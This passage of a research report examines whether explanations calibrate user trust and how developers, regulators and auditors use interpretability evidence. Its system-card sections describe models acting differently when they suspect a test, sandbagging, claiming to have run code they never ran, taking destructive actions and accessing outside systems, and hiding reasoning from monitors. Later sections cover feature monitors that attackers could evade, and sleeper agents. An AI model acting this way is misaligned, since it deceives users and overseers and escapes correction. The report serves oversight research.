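There isn't enough evidence yet to justify a minimum faithfulness score or a single leaderboard for understanding. Requiring published work to be actionable would also be premature, since it could exclude work like the discovery of induction heads.

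The rule about rerunning studies would be the easiest to enforce, because software can already do much of the checking. It would be hardest to apply to the most capable models, because companies usually keep their weights private. Independent auditors could be allowed to run the experiments on the developers' systems, but other researchers would have to trust the auditors' reports.

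## Do explanations help users trust AI systems the right amount?

Better research standards could make explanations more accurate, but users also have to draw the right conclusions from them. An accurate explanation can still do harm if it leads people to trust an unreliable system.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović et al., 2020) distinguishes trust, a user's attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. A user trusts a system to do a particular thing, such as give the right diagnosis, if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't. The system is trustworthy in that respect if it really can, so users may trust a system that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is.

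Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a diagnostic tool has accurate predictions and a polished interface. If a doctor trusts the tool because of the interface, that trust is unwarranted, because the doctor would trust the tool just as much if its predictions got worse. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the system worse or better, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

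Warranted trust in an AI system can come from seeing how it reaches its decisions or from evidence about its results. A patient, for example, might trust a doctor for citing good studies or for having a long record of correct diagnoses. An explanation can support the first kind of trust only if the user understands the system's actual reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning about the problem looks like.

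Many experiments measure whether people follow a system's advice. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

### More trust without better decisions

Explanations could reduce underreliance without improving decisions. In an invented example, a system gives 100 pieces of advice, and 80 are right. Users who reject advice decide for themselves and are right half the time. Without explanations, they accept 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 80% of both. They make 74 correct decisions in either case.

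| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All advice accepted | 64 | 80 |
| Right decisions after rejecting advice | 18 of 36 | 10 of 20 |
| Right decisions in total | 74 | 74 |

With the explanations, users accept eight more pieces of right advice, which gains them only four right decisions because they would have got the other four right anyway. They also accept eight more pieces of wrong advice, which loses them four right decisions. They now accept right and wrong advice equally often, so their acceptance no longer depends on whether the advice is right. A survey would still probably find that the explanations had increased trust.

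The result also depends on how accurate the system is. The same changes in acceptance would add almost four right decisions if 95 of the 100 pieces of advice were right, but would lead to between seven and eight fewer if only 50 were. An explanation that merely persuades people can therefore help the users of a very accurate system. This matters for interpreting experiments, because researchers often make half of the advice wrong to study overreliance.

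### Experiments with language models

Researchers had seen similar problems before language models became common. In experiments published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a simple model of apartment prices worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at correcting its large mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system, whether it was right or wrong.

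In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The last column is people's average accuracy across the right and wrong answers.

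| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers (%) | Agreed with wrong answers (%) | People's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. The sources in the study were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of sources that language models provide.

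Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged whether a model's answers to eight problems were right, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group had about 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
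| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted almost the same share of wrong answers whether or not they saw the model's reasoning. This result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that showing the reasoning makes people more likely to believe wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against an answer looks promising, since people who saw both accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

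### Explanations unconnected to the model's reasoning

The one-sided arguments in this experiment came from a model that hadn't produced the answers. People still rated them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning of the model that had answered. People's ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation described the system that gave the answer.

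A justification can be useful without describing how a model reached its answer. For example, a correct proof is a good reason to accept a mathematical answer, whoever wrote it. But users often mistake a justification for a description of the model's reasoning. In a preliminary study with 16 people, Kim and colleagues found that nine treated ChatGPT's explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had arrived at its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

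People may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether users noticed errors that researchers had put into a model's reasoning. Users' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which flawed or meaningless explanations increased trust.

### What the averages show

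*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) reports a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust across 90 studies, mostly of systems other than generative AI. This is a weak relationship, in which explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which can't show whether that trust was warranted.

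Explanations also had modest effects in studies of decision-making. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between options. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice. The improvement over advice alone was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with the highest.

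*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic average because it used a stricter test, whether people with AI advice do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. The users in the invented example would fail this test, because they were right 74 times and the system was right 80 times. In studies that gave people explanations but didn't tell them afterwards whether they had been right, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 standard deviations better.

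Feedback is a plausible remedy, since people need to learn when a convincing explanation comes with a wrong answer, but the evidence is tentative. Only 10 of the 74 studies included feedback, none varied it experimentally, and the range of plausible values for the 0.30 figure includes zero.

Results in medicine look more favourable. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and that diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But some of the improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. In one study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI help that included explanations, but these two figures don't show how much the explanations contributed.

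In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far along pregnancies were, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations too. The explanations didn't significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or said they trusted it. Their confidence in their own estimates did rise, perhaps partly because they were doing the task for the third time.

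### When explanations reduce overreliance

An explanation can help users reject a wrong answer if it contains a mistake they can recognise. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations given in its explanation, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so explanations from a better model might help users less because they would contain fewer obvious mistakes.

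Explanations can also help people recognize their own limits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could hand any case over to an AI system. Those who had seen an explanation of the system's general approach judged their own ability better and handed over cases more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the system's approach differed from theirs.

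Explanations can also help clinicians trust AI the right amount, but not under all conditions. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 57 studies, and in 11 of them clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Explanation quality influenced this, as did feedback and signals of how certain the system was. Three of the 11 also reported overreliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

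### Bad news about a system, or no explanation

People trust a system less when they learn that it has a serious limitation, but an explanation can make this drop in trust smaller. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants made their own decision about each candidate before seeing an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its reasoning. Halfway through, the researchers began giving them ratings of the candidates' personalities and told them that the AI didn't have this information.

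Agreement with the AI then fell by 11.5 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning, 8.7 points among those who saw brief reasoning and 9.0 points among those who saw more. The new information improved accuracy by 18.2 points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 points in the group with brief reasoning and 15.0 points in the group with more. The effects are small, and agreement would probably have fallen somewhat even without the warning, because the ratings also changed people's own opinions. Still, people who saw the reasoning made less use of information the AI lacked.

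People become less confident in a system when it offers no explanation, and they often doubt answers they should accept. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when answers came without sources, leaving out the explanation reduced agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by less than five.

Clinicians may refuse to use an unexplained AI system. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, describes a lack of transparency as a significant barrier to adoption, because clinicians must be able to justify decisions to themselves and their patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* contrasts the case for explanations with the view that clinicians don't need to know how each recommendation came about if they are satisfied that the system is accurate and reliable. Good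 test results can justify trust without an explanation, provided the tests resemble the cases in which people will use the system. An explanation could still help show when the tests don't resemble those cases.

### Evidence about a model's internals

The experiments with language models used explanations written by models. The studies in Haag's meta-analysis used explanations that showed how much each input mattered, gave similar examples, or described changes to the input that would alter the result. None of these explanations described a circuit or a sparse autoencoder feature, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to mechanistic interpretability.

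The findings about how people react to explanations probably carry over best. Users would usually see evidence about a model's internals as a label or short summary, which could be fluent and convincing without being correct. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that an explanation can be faithful without being understandable, and recommends testing whether explanations improve people's decisions. Measuring explanation utility, which is whether people predict a model better, isn't enough to test this, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could get better at predicting a model and worse at correcting its mistakes.

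The results may carry over less well when internal evidence contains information that older explanations lacked. For example, researchers have estimated a model's uncertainty from its activations, and these estimates could warn users about likely errors. In the invented example, if a warning cut acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 20% without affecting acceptance of right advice, right decisions would rise from 74 to 76. The gain is small because users are right only half the time when they decide for themselves. This may partly explain why, in a 2020 study that Palod and colleagues cite, showing people a system's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but not the accuracy of their decisions.

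Evidence from a model's internals may also support a claim about the whole system, such as that a lending model doesn't use an applicant's race. How often users agree with individual answers is then the wrong measure of their trust. Most users couldn't check such a claim themselves, so their trust would depend on an expert's judgement.

The test that Jacovi and colleagues propose would work here too. Researchers could show one group evidence from inside a sound model, show a second group the same kind of evidence from a copy with a planted fault, and give a third group descriptions of randomly chosen features. If all three groups trusted the model equally, the evidence would not be helping them, however accurate it was.

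## How much do developers, regulators and auditors rely on interpretability evidence?

Users of the most capable models usually have to rely on the developer to check claims about the models' internals, because few others can see the weights and activations. Developers report some of what they find in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models.

### What Anthropic examined

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, is an early case of a developer using interpretability evidence. The model behaved worse in tests after Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with being evaluated. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites Anthropic's analysis of internal activations in a 2025 safety audit as an example of concrete, well-validated work. The paper's definition of actionable work requires that it change a decision, and it's doubtful that the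 audit did. Anthropic learned roughly how misleading its tests might be, but it released the model and might well have done so without the experiment.

By April 2026 interpretability researchers had a formal place in Anthropic's approval process. Before Anthropic let its own staff use Claude Mythos Preview in agentic tools, a team from alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours testing it, running about a dozen assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card, this review missed the model's most concerning behaviours.

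Anthropic had also trained a sparse autoencoder on activations about two thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same set of summaries, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* describes an automated pipeline that used features like these to monitor samples of the model's training transcripts for deception and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this.

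Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public because, as Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*, general access would have given attackers previously unknown ways into nearly all important software. Anthropic could establish this by watching the model find the flaws, without interpretability evidence of how it found them.

In June, Anthropic reported that the next model, Claude Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, but the company still launched it.

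The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the method in more detail. Researchers used a natural language autoencoder to put activations into words, in four steps:

1. They took transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model.
2. An AI investigator, itself a version of Claude, read each transcript together with the translated activations. It looked for places where the internals differed from what the model had written, or went beyond it.
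3. Claude grouped the findings into patterns and rated how informative each was about the model's motivations.
4. People reviewed the results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists ten patterns. In one, the model internally recognized a test and then knowingly failed it. In another, the model appeared to decide to take a harmful action before it began its written reasoning about whether to do so.

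In one example, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, repeatedly steering the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the translated activations included the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model considered this possibility in its visible reasoning only much later, and briefly.

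In another case, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that one version had won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The translation of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

The first example is more useful because the conversation gave no other early sign that the model was treating it as a test. In the second, anyone who knew the model couldn't run code already knew the claim was false. The internals might add evidence that the model knowingly made up the result, but this is hard to confirm. Activations carry information about the rest of the conversation, so the autoencoder could have written that sentence whether or not the model was using the fact.

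Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns was a sign of significant misalignment and that they resembled those in earlier models. The researchers started from flagged transcripts, so the analysis can't show how common the patterns are. It also doesn't specify a rating at which a pattern would have counted as significant.

### The awareness score

The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 does give rates. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects this awareness to a specific choice the audited model made.

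cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An earlier figure for Mythos Preview, about 29% according to *Evaluation Awareness*, isn't directly comparable, because it counted transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

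cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The 43% could mean that the model behaves much better when it suspects a test, in which case its test results are too flattering. It could also mean that awareness affects mostly trivial choices. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, though cruder, did estimate the size of an effect.

An experiment without access to internals suggests that the effect may be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards) on a task where it could cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one artificial task. The model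 was also told that it was being tested, whereas the internal score is meant to detect unprompted suspicion.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), despite the rise in the awareness score.

### Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that their work on probes had informed the ones that now help detect misuse in public versions of Gemini. Such probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. They affect how Google responds to particular requests, which is a different decision from whether to release the model.

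In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI used the model's written reasoning to estimate how often the model deceived users. Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations, but it can omit what matters. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If future models get better at controlling what appears in their reasoning, developers will have a stronger reason to look at activations as well.

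### What changed Anthropic's risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four kinds of evidence support that claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment, which includes the work on model internals.

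Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found these incidents by searching transcripts, as described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It left out some transcripts that it should have included, and those contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, but found nothing else as serious.

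The evidence that changed the rating did not come from interpretability. This should not count as a failure of interpretability, because nobody would expect an analysis of activations to reveal a badly configured network.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, but describes Anthropic's risk ratings in general as "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement, which Mowshowitz thinks is usually right. Mowshowitz also asks what higher score on the biology tests would have triggered stricter treatment. The same question applies to the awareness score, where it would help to know whether 60% would be acceptable if 43% is.

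### Amodei's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He predicted more cautiously that within five to ten years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, somewhat like an MRI scan.

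Amodei expected examinations of models' internals to become a key part of testing the most capable models. This has partly happened. Anthropic now routinely includes such examinations in its assessments, and they have revealed things that the models' outputs didn't, such as a model's unspoken suspicion during the emotional support conversation that it was being tested.

As of December 2026, though, there is little evidence that the methods reliably detect most problems. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the worst problems, although interpretability researchers took part. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, did not clearly help AI agents investigate other models.

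The goal is also hard to check, because nobody knows how many problems a model has in total. If an interpretability team finds 12, it might have found most of them or very few. In audits of models with planted faults, the total is known, but planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Anthropic could make the goal testable by publishing how many problems each method found first, including those discovered only after release.

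### What the law requires

Amodei argued in 2025 against requiring companies to examine their models' internals, because the practice was so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require. Amodei preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. California later adopted a disclosure law, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't prescribe any interpretability test.

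Two articles of the EU AI Act deal directly with explanation. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has principles for how banks manage the risks of their models.

| Rule | What it asks for | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems must be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately | August 2026 in the Act as adopted |
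| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People whom certain decisions seriously affect can get a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 in the Act as adopted |
| EU code of practice | Developers of the most capable models evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and justify accepting the remaining risks | Published July 2025 |
| UK principles for banks | Banks consider how interpretable and explainable a model is when they rate its complexity | In force since May 2024 |

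In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the delay could last until December 2027.

None of these rules sets a score that an explanation has to reach, though some require other measurements. Article 13 makes providers state a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The code of practice tells developers to define measurable levels of risk, but primarily in terms of what a model can do. A developer could comply in full while understanding very little about how the model works.

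If a bank refuses someone a loan, it might explain under Article 86 that an AI system scored the application, that income and missed payments mattered most, and that an employee made the final decision. This explanation could be clear and meaningful even if no one had looked for a circuit in the model. It could also be wrong about the model, because the list of important factors may come from a simplified stand-in for the system, as in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Article 86 doesn't set a test for whether the list matches what the system computed.

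Amodei gives mortgage lending as a case in which the lack of explanations legally prevents the use of AI. US lenders must tell each rejected applicant the specific main reasons for the decision. A simple scoring model can supply those reasons, and input attribution might supply them for a more complicated model. The requirement is a barrier to using a language model that no one can explain reliably, but meeting it may not require the complete account of the model that ambitious researchers want.

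Older rules for banks did not depend on an account of a model's internal workings either. US guidance from 2011 told banks to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with outcomes. Monitoring and comparing outcomes can work for an opaque model, but checking conceptual soundness is much harder for a neural network because nobody designed the procedure it follows.

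### Adoption in banks and other regulated firms

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they use, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The main reason for partial understanding was the use of models from other companies. The firms rated themselves, and they presumably set a lower bar for "complete understanding" than an interpretability researcher would.

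The survey also shows that lack of understanding doesn't necessarily stop adoption, since these firms were using the technology anyway. Better interpretability methods may not help them much, because a bank that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* lists this lack of access among the main obstacles to practical use, along with the specialist knowledge and software that the methods require.

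Some banks are nevertheless working on it. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a podcast published in October, features two quantitative analysts at Barclays discussing their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The podcast is good evidence of interest inside a large bank, but it doesn't show that a supervisor has accepted the method or that Barclays has approved or rejected a system because of it.

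Lan and colleagues say adoption is slow in areas such as medicine and autonomous systems because nobody can certify whether a finding is valid. That is plausible, but they don't show that it is the main cause. A hospital might ignore even a certified finding about a circuit because it doesn't help anyone decide how to treat a patient.

### Access for outside auditors

Regulators and customers could rely on independent auditors instead of developers' own reports. Several leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results are useful.

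METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It had access to the model with visible reasoning for ten business days. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and on background information about earlier models. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.2, METR again used model access and information from Anthropic, and it referred readers to a separate assessment for which it had seen much more of Anthropic's internal information.

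METR was open about these conditions, and behavioural tests can measure the ability to do research fairly directly. A claim that a model has no hidden goals would be harder to audit in this way. Auditors would need the activations, enough time to run controls, and permission to publish a result that the developer disliked, and even then they could report only on what they had examined.

### How partial understanding can mislead

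Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. Suppose researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and announce that they found no deception circuit. The circuit could be in the other 70%. (Nobody can currently measure this percentage, so the example is hypothetical.)

A rough calculation shows how little such a result should reassure anyone. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model had such a circuit, that the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the researchers would certainly have recognised it. After they find nothing, the chance is

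0.10 × 0.70 / (1 − 0.10 × 0.30) = 0.072

The probability that the model has a deception circuit falls from 10% to about 7%. If researchers would have recognised the circuit only half the time, it falls to 8.6%. With 90% coverage and perfect recognition, it would fall to about 1%. Researchers could report "We found no deception circuit" in all three cases.

Even a targeted search of a model's features can miss some that matter. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that checks the 1,000 autoencoder features most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and declares the model safer. Features with innocent-sounding labels could still contribute to deception. A team could also remove a circuit but miss a backup pathway that takes over its function.

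Some failures happen only after release. A steering vector that works on test data may stop working on new slang or in another language, without producing an error message. A monitor that tracks autoencoder features can also fail without warning. Publishing the details may make this worse, because attackers who know which features a monitor tracks can look for inputs that don't activate them. Regulators who want disclosure face a trade-off. Barez and colleagues don't think the risk justifies restricting research, because openness also lets outsiders find flaws.

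Barez and colleagues mainly propose that researchers state their coverage precisely. Researchers would write that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than claim that no such circuit exists. They would also combine the analysis with behavioural and adversarial tests. For most services, Barez and colleagues suggest making deployment conditional on rigorously defined practical thresholds rather than complete understanding, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. They don't say what the thresholds should be.

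### Why use imperfect evidence at all?

Some failures are very hard to find from behaviour alone. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears in the input. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never see the bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work that detected it from the models' activations, which shows that activations can reveal problems that ordinary tests miss. Researchers planted these faults deliberately, so naturally occurring deception might be harder to detect this way. Amodei argues more generally that each advance in interpretability makes problems somewhat easier to diagnose, so even partial progress is useful.

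How much it adds depends on whether the two kinds of evidence miss the same problems. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of dangerous models, and an internal check catches 30% of those that the tests miss. Together they catch

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86

or 86%. If the internal check catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, the total stays at 80%.

The gain can also disappear if developers trust the internal check enough to cut back their behavioural tests. If the reduced tests catch only 70%, and the internal check still catches 30% of the rest, the total is 79%, slightly worse than with the original tests alone.
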